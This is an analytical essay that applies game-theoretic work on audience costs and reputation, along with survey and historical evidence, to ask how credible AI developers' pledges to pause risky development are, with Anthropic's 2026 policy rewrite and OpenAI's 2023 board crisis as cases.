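So far every developer has made the promise, but one that already knows its costs can decline, and the penalty affects that choice too. Suppose that a promise brings in goodwill and recruits worth 2, which the developer keeps whatever happens later, and that the trigger is certain to occur. If the penalty is 1, a developer with no intention of pausing gains 2 and loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Every developer makes the promise, and 30 percent keep it. If the penalty is 3, a developer with no intention of pausing would lose 1 overall, so it doesn't make the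 promise. Only developers with costs of 4 or less now find the promise worth making, and all of them keep it. Credibility rises from 30 percent to 100 percent, mostly because developers that would break the promise no longer make it.

The penalty for backing down deters bluffing only if the developer expects to be tested. If the trigger has only an even chance of arriving, a penalty of 3 becomes an expected penalty of 1.5, which is less than the goodwill is worth. Every developer then promises again, and the chance of follow-through drops back to 50 percent. A company that thinks dangerous capabilities are far off, or that it will get to decide whether they have arrived, can make a very stern promise at little risk.

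### When a larger penalty hurts

A developer takes a risk if it commits before it knows how much it would lose by pausing. In the example where the trigger is certain to occur, a promise with a penalty of 1 leaves the developer worse off by 0.75 on average, counting both the pauses it would not otherwise have chosen and the penalties it accepts when it backs down. With a penalty of 3, the average loss is 1.95. If the goodwill from promising is worth only 1, the developer gains overall from the weaker promise but loses from the stronger one, even though more people would believe the stronger one.

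Özyurt finds a less obvious problem. In Fearon's model each side always does better if its own audience is harsher. Özyurt keeps the rest of the model but assumes that each side may be a committed type who never backs down, whatever the stakes. An ordinary player can then gain by being mistaken for one. In equilibrium (when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone), player i backs down at the rate

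cⱼ / (v + cⱼt),

where cⱼ is the speed at which the *other* player's audience cost grows. Waiting gets more expensive for player j each week, so j will wait only if i is likely enough to quit. The harsher j's audience, the faster i has to quit to keep j waiting. But if i was expected to quit quickly and is still there, it soon looks like a committed type.

Suppose the two states from before compete for a prize of 10, with a war cost of 20 and audience costs growing by 2 and 1 a week, and each has a 50 percent chance of being a committed type. The state with the harsher audience now has a 25 percent chance of giving up at the start, while the other state never gives up at that point. An ordinary state can expect to gain 2.5 if it has the milder audience and nothing if it has the harsher one. Özyurt shows that this reversal occurs when the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or when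 committed types are common enough. The harsher audience hurts a state here because the penalty grows faster; a penalty that is larger from the outset still helps.

Two opponents who have both made it hard to back down can also end up fighting over something neither thought worth a war. This risk is one reason a government or company might prefer a promise it can get out of.

### What the survey experiments found

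The models assume that audiences punish leaders who make threats and then back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested this by describing invented crises in public opinion surveys. In these crises, a foreign country invaded its neighbor. Some respondents read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in approval came from the threat and the retreat. Tomz varied the invading country's type of government, motives and power, as well as the American interests at stake. The president lost approval for backing down in all these conditions, and lost more when he had escalated further before retreating. The loss was also especially large among politically active citizens.

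Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, put the penalty Tomz found for backing down at 16 percentage points. They also report that 72 percent of his respondents said they disapproved because the president had been inconsistent, or 61 percent after excluding those who thought he had been incompetent.

Their own experiment added the case most like a broken pledge to pause, in which a leader promises to hold back and then goes ahead. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and randomly assigned them to six versions of the invasion story. In two versions, the president explained his change of course by citing new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with him.

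| What the president did | Respondents | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Said the U.S. would stay out, and stayed out | 369 | 51% |
| Threatened to intervene, then stayed out | 372 | 29% |
| The same, citing new information | 378 | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene, then sent troops | 365 | 53% |
| Said the U.S. would stay out, then sent troops | 372 | 41% |
| The same, citing new information | 370 | 51% |

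The president lost 22 points for breaking a threat, compared with staying out all along, and 12 points for breaking a promise of restraint, compared with having threatened force and used it. Levy and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the wording. The threat named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could easily tell that the president had broken it. The promise to stay out named no conditions, and people may have read it as "for now". If that is right, people would punish a company more for breaking a pledge to pause at a stated threshold than for breaking a general promise to be careful. The experiment did not vary the wording, so it cannot confirm this.

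Giving an excuse affected approval more than breaking the commitment did. A president who withdrew his threat and cited new information was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. When a president broke a promise of restraint, the same excuse reduced the penalty to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) had introduced this test in an earlier survey, in which 33 percent approved of a president who stayed out from the start and 39 percent approved of one who made a threat, learned something new and backed down. That gain was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a penalty.

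An excuse for backing down can work even when it comes from a speaker people don't trust. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, told respondents that the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". Respondents punished a broken threat regardless of party, but both Trump and Obama reduced the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest. Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted his excuse.

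Anthropic likewise cited new information, among other reasons, when it changed its policy in 2026. An AI developer usually knows more about its own models than anyone else, so it will almost always have new information to cite. But some of that information will be true, and an audience that punished every policy change would teach companies to ignore what they learn.

### What the respondents were punishing

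Part of the measured penalty for backing down may be a reaction to the original threat rather than to the retreat. Experiments usually compare a leader who stays out with one who threatens and then retreats. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that the second leader was not only inconsistent but also made a threat that some people disliked from the start. They designed an experiment to separate the two effects and called the penalty for making the threat a belligerence cost. They concluded that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties varies considerably among a leader's supporters.

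If investors dislike a company's pledge to pause, the company loses some of their support when it makes the pledge, whether or not it later keeps its word. Backing down might even win some of that support back. A penalty makes a company more likely to keep its pledge only to the extent that keeping the pledge avoids the penalty.

*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, a 2019 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, raises a related problem about competence. The survey stories seldom explain why the leader backed down. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a plain-language account of this criticism, says that respondents guess at the reason and may conclude that he doesn't know what he is doing. If they do, the researcher mistakes disapproval of his incompetence for a penalty for breaking a promise. But when Levy and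 colleagues asked follow-up questions, worries about whether other countries would believe future American promises did more to explain disapproval than judgments of competence did. Still, people may not be good at saying why they disapprove, and the two concerns are hard to separate in practice.

The basic results hold up outside the United States. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They found similar patterns across the seven countries.

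A penalty for backing down can exist in every case and still be too small to prevent it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the political damage from going to war, so his results could not settle whether a threat was credible. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval for every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. For a company's pledge to pause, the matching comparison is between the anger it would face if it carried on and the losses it would take if it stopped. A 12-point fall in approval is hard to weigh against those losses until someone measures both in the same units.

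How much people object to backing down also depends on the subject of the threat. Clark's *Trade Rage* reports surveys in which Americans disapproved of the president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported his decision to back down, apparently because they didn't want to pay higher prices. Customers who rely on an AI model for their work are in much the same position when its developer promises to withdraw it.

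### The objection from history

Survey respondents read a short story about a broken threat, while real voters hear about one, if at all, among much other news. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found "hardly any" evidence of them. They chose cases that ought to have favored the theory, with clear ultimatums or public talk of national honor. In none of these cases did a public that had opposed the use of force punish a leader simply for failing to carry out a threat.

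They give several reasons. Leaders avoided committing themselves so firmly, and an older study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders left the time, place and trigger of their threats vague, so when they wanted to retreat, they could claim that the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant, or that some lesser measure had fulfilled the threat. Publics cared more about whether the policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier speech. They also cared about national honor even when nobody had made a threat, so a leader could not avoid their disapproval by keeping quiet.

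Snyder and Borghard also doubt that the targets of threats understand the mechanism. A foreign ruler has to notice the leader's domestic audience, judge whether it would punish a retreat, and recognize that the leader worries about it. People tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to explain its actions by its character. A company's competitors may also fail to understand the mechanism, since they seldom know what its engineers were told when they were hired.

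In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the British public would have punished a retreat even if the government had made no public commitment. When the government published its uncompromising letters to France, the public was already furious about the French presence at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and ministers were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. Observers thought that publishing the letters had made it hard for the government to back down, so the case can easily be mistaken for evidence that public commitments have this effect.

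Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), a study of great-power crises, came to similar conclusions. By Özyurt's summary of this research, leaders rarely use the mechanism. Several prominent statistical studies had found that democracies, whose voters can punish a leader, did better in disputes. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged that evidence. In work that Snyder and Borghard cite, they showed that most of the disputes in those studies' databases contained no relevant threat. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), they then used data on actual threats and found that threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states.

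Defenders of the theory answer that the theory itself predicts that historians will rarely see the penalty imposed. If the penalty is severe, sensible leaders make only threats they mean to carry out, and almost nobody incurs it. In the numerical example above, a penalty of 3 deters all the bluffers, so an observer would find no broken promises and no punishments. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz has called audience costs the "dark matter" of the field for this reason. Snyder and Borghard think the answer goes too far. They argue that the theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so researchers can look at what happens to them.

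Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco tried to get around the problem in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) by using a formal model to infer audience costs for 125 countries. They found that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, since its threats are more credible. But they also concluded that higher audience costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful, because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. These estimates depend on the model being right, so they are unlikely to convince someone who doubts its account of how leaders think.

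Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, offers another explanation for the missing advantage of democracies. Most dictators also depend on people who can remove them, such as party officials or generals. When she separated the kinds of dictatorship, democracies did no better than most of them. The main exceptions were dictators who controlled the secret police and appointments, and regimes too new or unstable for outsiders to judge. On her account, the lack of a difference between democracies and dictatorships may mean that both face audience costs, rather than that neither does.

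The historical evidence seems enough to reject the strong claim that audience costs decide most crises. It leaves room for the weaker claim that a clear promise on a subject the audience already cares about makes retreat somewhat more damaging. A company whose staff joined because they were worried about AI would be a good place to look for this effect.

### Who can punish a company

Weeks sets three conditions for an audience to make a leader's commitments believable. Its members must be able and willing to act together. They must think backing down is worse than never having committed. And outsiders must be able to see that the audience might act.

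Acting together is difficult because each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Weeks compares it to the stag hunt, a game theory example in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A researcher who resigns alone over a broken pledge loses a job and changes little. A hundred resigning together would create a serious problem for the company, but each has to be confident that the others will go. Weeks adds that people seldom punish a leader whose fall would bring them down as well. Employees who own shares in their company are in that position, since enforcing a pause could reduce the value of their savings.

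In November 2023, OpenAI's employees acted together to punish the directors for a decision and demand that they reverse it. Under the follow-through rule, this raised the cost of standing firm, C, but added nothing to the penalty for backing down. An organized audience therefore makes a promise more believable only if its members want the promise kept.

Few of a developer's other audiences meet all three conditions. Customers can leave easily, but they mostly want the product. A few large investors can coordinate, but they would bear much of the cost of a pause. Outside safety researchers strongly dislike broken pledges but can withhold little besides their approval. Legislators have a lot of power but are slow to use it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids the coordination problem when a large developer breaches its own published framework, but it does little about revisions to that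 framework.

### Companies that missed their climate targets

Corporate targets for greenhouse gas emissions are a larger sample of voluntary promises that came due. Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020 (*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025). About 9 percent (88 companies) missed their targets. Another 31 percent (320 companies) had targets that disappeared, and the public never learned whether they were met.

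Jiang, Kim and Lu found that missing a target had no significant effect on companies' share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from their shareholders. Yet the companies' press coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets. They had benefited from making the promise and faced no detectable penalty for breaking it, and in the earlier example every bluffer makes the promise under those conditions.

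There are some reasons to expect AI companies to fare worse. Few people were watching when 2020 emissions targets came due, and a company that narrowly misses such a target has not said it changed its mind. A pledge to pause dangerous AI research is much easier to remember, and a small group of experts reads every revision. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that a free press is an important determinant of audience costs between states. This fits the climate result, since people cannot punish a failure they haven't heard about. But attention alone is not enough for punishment. Companies can also back down quietly, and more than three times as many dropped their climate targets without saying so as admitted missing them.

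### What Anthropic paid in 2026

The penalty for Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is hard to measure. Its shares were not publicly traded in February 2026, so there was no daily price to show how investors reacted. Private investors set a price only when they negotiate a new funding round, and by then they are also judging sales, new models and the state of the market. Customers who change their spending on Claude may also be responding to any of these factors. The most informative figures would be the share of safety researchers who turned down job offers before and after the change, and the number of staff who left because of it, but only the company can compile them.

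Outsiders can observe mostly criticism, and Kertzer and Brutger's distinction helps in interpreting it. Oliver Habryka objected largely to Anthropic making the promise in the first place, so the company could not have avoided his complaint by keeping the promise for another year. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund came closer to objecting to the withdrawal itself, though they preferred it to a pledge the company wouldn't have kept.

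Organizations that rate AI companies on safety face a similar choice. A rater that scores the wording of commitments has a clear reason to mark Anthropic down, while one that gives credit for disclosure might mark it up for the regular risk reports its new policy added. If some ratings fell and others rose, the average would change very little, even if every rater had noticed the new policy.

A low visible penalty could mean that the audience did not care much, in which case it will do little to hold Anthropic to its next promise. It could also mean that the audience accepted the excuse, as most respondents did in the experiments, and would have reacted more strongly to an unexplained reversal or to the release of a model that the old rules forbade. Anthropic changed the policy before the trigger arrived, so we don't know how the audience would react to such a release.

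### Whether a second reversal costs less

The people most disappointed by a first reversal are the most likely to have left. Those who stay have shown they can tolerate it, and those who join afterward have read about it and probably expect less. Suppose the whole penalty of 3 in the earlier example came from people who had relied on the pledge, and half of them have left. The penalty for breaking the next promise then falls to 1.5, and the chance of follow-through falls from 50 to 35 percent, even if the developer's view of pausing hasn't changed.

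Repeated excuses may have the opposite effect. A company can blame new information once without much trouble. If it does so every time a promise becomes hard to keep, people may decide that it should have foreseen the problem or that it never meant what it said. It would then face the penalty it escaped the first time, perhaps increased because of the earlier retreat. The finding that Democrats accepted a justification even from Trump, whom they distrusted, counts against this. But respondents in that experiment judged a single retreat in an invented crisis, not repeated retreats by the same leader.

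For an AI company, the two effects probably fall on different people. Staff and customers can leave after a first reversal, so those who stay should be more tolerant of a second. Legislators and journalists who are disappointed can keep a record instead of leaving, and a second reversal would give a legislator who wanted binding rules a better argument than the first did. The wording of the next promise also limits what anyone can punish. Anthropic now presents most of its safety plans as goals, so its critics have less to hold it to.

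## How one reversal changes what observers expect next

People learn from seeing a company back down, even if they would never punish it for doing so. They can't see B, the value the developer places on a pause, so they estimate it from the developer's conduct. Economists describe reputation as this kind of inference. An actor belongs to one of several types with different aims, only the actor knows which, and observers revise their beliefs each time it acts.

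### Why an uncommitted actor imitates a committed one

The standard model is about a chain store with a monopoly in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Suppose the chain earns 2 in a town where no rival opens, earns nothing if it shares, and loses 1 if it fights. A rival that opens gains ½ if the chain shares and loses ½ if the chain fights.

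The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the chain's payoffs, it can't scare off later rivals by fighting the first few, although that seems the obvious strategy. In the last town the chain has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market. A fight in the second-last town therefore can't deter the last rival, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens a store and the chain never fights.

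*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small doubt about whether the chain prefers sharing to fighting. Suppose rivals think there is a 10 percent chance that the chain is a committed type, which prefers fighting and always fights. An ordinary chain can now gain by imitating the committed type. While four or more towns remain, an ordinary chain would fight often enough to keep every rival out. With three towns left, the next rival opens, and an ordinary chain fights one time in three. Counting the committed type, the rival faces a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. If the chain fights, the chance that it is the committed type rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. If it shares, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and the last two rivals open as well.

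Even if the chance of a committed type is only one in a thousand, rivals stay away as long as more than ten towns remain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result from a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that they may have misunderstood the firm and that it might fight automatically, whatever the cost. Suppose every rival could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would by sharing the market. If rivals initially see about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm fights automatically, a firm that always fights will face at most four of them, however many towns it serves. If they see a one-in-a-billion chance, it will face at most 14. Milgrom and Roberts also show that a firm will pay more for a reputation if it can use that reputation more often or sooner.

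A developer that expects to reach several pause triggers may likewise dislike pausing but still pause at the first one, so that staff and officials go on relying on its later promises. Outsiders learn little from that early pause if committed and uncommitted developers would both have made it. They would learn more from a pause at what the developer expects to be the last important trigger, because by then it has little reason to protect its reputation. But the last trigger may well concern the most dangerous model, and that is when an uncommitted developer has the least reason to act as if it were committed.

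### Why a single concession can be final

In both models only an ordinary firm gives in, so one concession proves that the firm is ordinary. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals never change their minds after that, even if the chain fights the next one. The chain then has no reason to fight, because it would lose 1 and convince nobody. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a firm that has failed to fight never fights again, and that every later rival opens.

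If this were true of AI companies, a developer that had broken one pledge to pause would have no reputation left to protect, so nobody should believe its next pledge unless it had some other reason to pause. Kreps and Wilson admit that they built the model so that a reputation breaks easily, and add that "[t]he power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility". If a chain could share one market with a rival and still frighten later rivals, it would have less reason to fight the first one.

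Milgrom and Roberts also point out that a firm can profit from its reputation even when every rival privately knows that the firm would rather share the market than fight, as long as each rival is unsure what the others know. The firm may then fight to protect its reputation, and a rival that expects this will stay out. In their example with two rivals, a threat that both know to be empty still deters one of them.

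A public reversal can matter even to people who had already lost faith in a commitment. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, some readers, including Williams and Freund, already doubted that the company would ever pause. But a skeptic couldn't tell how many recruits, officials and competitors shared those doubts, and Anthropic could still benefit from appearing bound. After the announcement, everyone could see that Anthropic had given up the general pledge, and knew that everyone else had seen it too.

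### When a reversal is evidence and not proof

Even a developer that sincerely wants to pause may fail to, because it misjudges the danger or loses an internal argument. So suppose the committed type follows through 95 percent of the time and the other type 30 percent, because pausing sometimes suits it. If observers initially think the two types are equally likely, they expect follow-through with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 62.5 percent.

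Then the developer backs down. A committed type does this 5 percent of the time and the other type 70 percent, so the chance that the developer is committed becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.07.

Expected follow-through at the next trigger falls to about 34 percent. The table shows what happens if the developer then carries out its promises.

| What observers have seen | Chance that the developer is committed | Expected follow-through next time |
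|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 62.5% |
| One reversal | 7% | 34% |
| The reversal, then one follow-through | 18% | 42% |
| The reversal, then two follow-throughs | 42% | 57% |
| The reversal, then three follow-throughs | 69% | 75% |

The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the chance that the developer is committed divided by the chance that it isn't. A reversal divides the odds by 14, which is 0.70/0.05. Each follow-through multiplies them by about 3.2, which is 0.95/0.30. Two follow-throughs nearly make up for one reversal, and three more than make up for it. A reversal changes the odds more than a follow-through does in this example because a committed developer rarely backs down, while an uncommitted one pauses fairly often.

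The order makes no difference. A developer that had already followed through three times would start at 97 percent and drop to 69 percent after one reversal. A good record therefore gives some protection, but a company that backs down in its first real test has no such record.

A second reversal immediately after the first would reduce the chance that the developer is committed from 7 percent to about half a percent. But expected follow-through would fall only 4 points, from 34 to 30 percent, compared with 28 points the first time. The developer therefore has less to lose by backing down again, whether or not its angriest critics have left. Expected follow-through never falls below 30 percent in this example because even the uncommitted type pauses when it has its own reasons to. Someone judging a company with a bad record should focus less on its character and more on whether a pause would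 serve its interests.

### Unclear triggers and cheap pauses

So far, observers have known that the trigger was met. Suppose instead that they see a warning sign that is right only half the time, that neither type of developer pauses after a false alarm, and that the developer carries on. A committed developer would do this with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the other type with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85. The chance that the developer is committed falls from 50 to 38 percent, compared with 7 percent when observers know the trigger was met, and expected follow-through at a real trigger falls only to 55 percent.

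An unclear trigger protects an honest developer from unfair blame, but it also lets a dishonest one escape most of the blame it deserves. In this example, the unclear trigger doesn't weaken the evidence from a pause, since neither type pauses after a false alarm. A pause becomes weaker evidence if developers also delay models for ordinary business reasons. Suppose both types have a 50 percent chance of needing such a delay. A committed developer would then pause 97.5 percent of the time and an uncommitted one 65 percent, so a pause would multiply the odds that the developer is committed by only 1.5.

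How much a developer gives up by pausing matters in a similar way. When it gives up little, perhaps because the model wasn't ready for sale, nearly any developer will pause. If the committed type follows through 99 percent of the time in such cases and the other type 80 percent, an easy pause raises the chance that a developer is committed from 50 percent to only 55. A developer that had backed down once, when pausing meant giving up the normal amount, would need 13 easy pauses to get back above 50 percent. For a developer that started at 50 percent, failing to make an easy pause would lower the chance to about 5 percent, because it would have had so little excuse.

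An expensive pause can more than make up for an ordinary reversal. If a committed developer would pause 80 percent of the time and an uncommitted one 5 percent, one pause multiplies the odds that the developer is committed by 16. Failing to pause would do much less damage than an ordinary reversal, leaving the chance that the developer is committed at 17 percent.

Anthropic's rewrite calls for different numbers again, because the company says it had not reached a trigger that required a pause. Suppose a committed developer would have changed the policy in those circumstances one time in five, and an uncommitted one three times in five. The odds that Anthropic is committed then fall by a factor of 3, which takes the probability from 50 to 25 percent, and expected follow-through goes to 46 percent. Much of the dispute about what the rewrite revealed is about how much likelier an uncommitted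 developer was to make the change. Someone persuaded by the company's argument that a lone pause would help nobody should bring the two developers' probabilities closer together, since a developer that cared about safety would have accepted the argument too. Someone who thinks a committed developer would have kept the pledge and lobbied harder for regulation should move them further apart.

OpenAI's board fits the example even less well. It gave way in 2023 because it lacked power, and a committed board in the same position would have been almost as likely to give way as an uncommitted one.

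### If the company may have changed

A reputation can recover even after a damning reversal if observers think the actor's type may have changed since. In the model in Phelan's *Public trust and government betrayal* (2006), households decide each period whether to produce goods, and the government then either collects a normal tax or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government never confiscates, while an opportunistic one may. At the start of each period, there is a small chance that one type has replaced the other, and households can't see whether it has.

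If a government's type could never change, a single confiscation would end production forever, much as one concession ends the chain store's reputation. But with even a tiny chance of change, an opportunist gains by behaving well for a while, because each period without a confiscation makes it more plausible that a trustworthy government has taken over. It can't always behave well, though, because households would then have no reason to hold back after a confiscation, and the opportunist would lose nothing by confiscating. Phelan shows that the opportunist instead chooses at random whether to confiscate for a limited number of periods, and that the share of households producing rises with each period without a confiscation.

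Let m be the chance, in households' eyes, that the government is trustworthy. Let e be the chance per period that an opportunist gives way to a trustworthy government, d the chance of the opposite change, and m* the level of m at which households would produce even if they expected every opportunist to confiscate. After a confiscation, m starts again at e. While m is below m*, each quiet period changes it to

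m(1 − e − d)/m* + e.

If m* is 50 percent and d and e are both 5 percent, m rises from 5 to 14 to 30 to 59 percent, so households fully trust the government again after three quiet periods. With the same m* and d, they need six quiet periods if e is 1 percent and nine if e is 0.1 percent.

The risk of another confiscation stays high during the recovery. With e at 5 percent, the risk is 50 percent in each of the first three periods and 41 percent in the fourth, when every household is producing again. It then falls to 5 percent. Any remaining opportunist is certain to confiscate in the fourth period, because it has the most to take then and can't improve its reputation enough to make waiting worthwhile. So a government's good behavior is weaker evidence while people are still wary than after they have come to depend on it.

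A company's willingness to pause can also change without outsiders noticing, as employees leave, investors arrive or executives change their minds. If it keeps the same leaders after a reversal and gives the same account of its reasons, outsiders have little reason to think it has changed, so in Phelan's terms e is small and trust should return slowly. Replacing the leaders is a visible change, so it should speed up the recovery if observers think the new ones are different. Hidden changes can also make a company less willing to pause. Even after a long good record, households in this example never put the chance that the government is trustworthy above 95 percent, and people who rely on an AI company should likewise allow for changes they haven't noticed.

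In Phelan's model, the more households produce, the more the government can seize by betraying their trust. A developer that ignores a trigger, by contrast, gains mainly by keeping up with its rivals, whether or not anyone trusted its promise. The exact timing of betrayals in the model may therefore not apply to AI companies.

### If the reputation belongs to the leader

Observers could also attach the record to a person and start afresh when that person leaves. In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) compare a case where a country as a whole has a record for honesty with one where each leader has a separate record. In both cases, leaders keep their word so that other governments will believe them in later crises. But if the record is personal, citizens have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, because the successor doesn't inherit the damage. The risk of removal gives leaders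 more reason to be honest, so other governments have more reason to believe a leader whom citizens can remove.

McGillivray and Smith (2000) work out the incentives in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*. Suppose two countries each earn 3 a period when both cooperate and 2 when neither does, and a country that cheats a cooperating partner earns 4 in that period. If the partner then never cooperates again, a country has no reason to cheat as long as it values next period's earnings at least half as much as this period's. Now suppose the partner withholds cooperation only while the leader who cheated is in office, and citizens respond by replacing that leader. If holding office is worth 3 a period to a leader, he will cooperate even if he values the next period only a quarter as much as the present one.

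The citizens must be willing to replace the leader. If they do, they regain a payoff of 1 per period, starting in the next period. If they value each period at 80 percent of the one before, this is worth 4 in total, so they will remove him only if doing so costs them 4 or less. If it costs more, the dispute can last until he leaves for some other reason. McGillivray and Smith cite Jordan, which lost aid from the Gulf states after it failed to enforce sanctions on Iraq around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Those states offered support again soon after King Hussein died in February 1999, although his son Abdullah had made few if any real policy changes.

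McGillivray and Smith write that their theory applies to firms as well as nations, since both have agents who make decisions for others. The theory suggests that a company can repair its reputation by replacing the people who backed down, and that distrust should last if it keeps them. It also suggests that outsiders should consider how hard the leaders would be to remove. After hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to resign over the dismissal of their chief executive in 2023, outsiders had good reason to doubt that a future board would dismiss him for breaking a safety promise. Fear of dismissal would therefore give him less reason to keep one.

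Their model has one clearly responsible leader, and companies often don't. Anthropic changed its pledge with its board's approval, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, did not work there when it made the original pledge. It isn't clear whose departure would restore the company's credibility. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman and then backed down left the board. Their successors had no record of giving way under pressure, but they were chosen after the staff and the chief executive had won the dispute. Outsiders could reasonably doubt that they would be as willing to oppose management as the directors who left.

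A firm's reputation can also outlast its leaders. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), an online summary of a later chapter by David Kreps on corporate culture, credits him with separating a reputation from the people who hold it at a given time. A new chief executive therefore has a reason to protect a good reputation inherited from earlier leaders and, by the same logic, can't escape a bad one just by being new.

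International relations researchers increasingly agree that both states and leaders have reputations, according to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*. To include this in the worked example, suppose observers think it equally likely that the willingness to pause lies in the company, so that new leaders change nothing, or in the leaders, so that their successors start with a 50 percent chance of being committed. After one reversal and a change of leaders, the chance that the developer is committed is halfway between 7 and 50 percent, or about 28 percent. Expected follow-through is then 48 percent, up from 34 percent if the leaders stay but below the 62.5 percent expected if a change of leaders erased the past entirely.

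### If the reputation is for honesty

Anne Sartori's theory of diplomacy in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) is about whether a state tells the truth, not whether it is tough. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to make others believe its next threat, so states have a reason to admit when an issue isn't worth a fight to them and to save their threats for issues that are. A state that concedes openly may lose the dispute, but it keeps its credibility.

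Suppose a developer gains goodwill worth 2 each time it makes a promise to pause that people believe, and is willing to pause on half of all occasions. If it promises only on those, it gains 1 per occasion on average. On the other occasions it could bluff and gain 2 now, but once caught it would never be believed again. Honesty is the better choice if the developer values each occasion at least two thirds as much as the one before, because the future goodwill is then worth at least 2. If the conditions for a pause arise only half the time, a bluff has an even chance of exposure, and the developer must value each occasion at least 80 percent as much as the one before for honesty to remain the better choice. Bluffing is therefore more attractive to a company that is in a hurry or expects nobody to check.

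By this standard, Anthropic's open rewrite of its pause pledge was partly to its credit. A dishonest developer that no longer meant to pause could have kept the pledge, continued to recruit people with it, and later decided that no model had quite reached the threshold. If an honest developer that had changed its mind would announce the change 80 percent of the time, and a dishonest one 20 percent, the announcement would multiply the odds that the developer is honest by 4. It would also lower the odds that the developer will accept the losses from a pause. People may reasonably believe more of what Anthropic says about its plans while expecting it to pause less often.

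That credit depends on whether the original pledge was honest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and other critics say that Anthropic's staff described the commitment as far firmer than it proved to be. If its leaders knew at the time that they might drop the pledge when it became inconvenient, their admission in 2026 ended a misleading impression that had benefited the company for more than two years. If they sincerely expected to keep it, they were wrong about the future but truthful about their intentions. Readers can't tell which from the text of the rewrite. Executives' private statements from before the change would be better evidence.

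A company with a reputation for honesty can keep its leaders when they change course, as long as they say so before anyone has relied on the old promise for too long. If observers have caught the leaders in a bluff, replacing them helps only to the extent that people blame the leaders and not the company.

### Where the probabilities come from

Kreps and Wilson themselves raised the most serious objection to this approach. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, and they wrote that nothing in game theory helps with that choice. Nobody has a list of the types of AI developer or knows how often each would pause. The figures of 95 and 30 percent are invented, so the answer of 7 percent looks more exact than anything an observer could know.

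A reversal lowers credibility as long as uncommitted developers are more likely to back down than committed ones, which few people would dispute. That conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures, but how far credibility falls does. Each row below starts from even odds that the developer is committed.

| Follow-through by committed type / other type | Chance of being committed after one reversal | Expected follow-through, before and after | Follow-throughs needed to pass the starting point |
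|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 30% | 1% | 64.5%, then 31% | 4 |
| 95% / 30% | 7% | 62.5%, then 34% | 3 |
| 95% / 60% | 11% | 77.5%, then 64% | 5 |
| 80% / 30% | 22% | 55%, then 41% | 2 |
| 60% / 50% | 44% | 55%, then 54% | 2 |

Two observers can therefore agree about what a company did but disagree about how much it matters. Someone who thinks all developers respond to competition in much the same way has beliefs similar to those in the last row, and should hardly change their forecast after a reversal. The forecast should change a great deal for someone who thinks a few companies are different. If both write their numbers down, they can at least see what they disagree about.

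In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the firm's rivals could also suspect that it will fight until a particular number of towns remain and then stop, and the outcome would be much the same. Milgrom and Roberts suggest choosing, among possible types, one whose presence leads to behavior that doesn't refute it. The theory can be useful even if people don't calculate anything, as long as they revise their expectations in roughly the right direction, which researchers can test.

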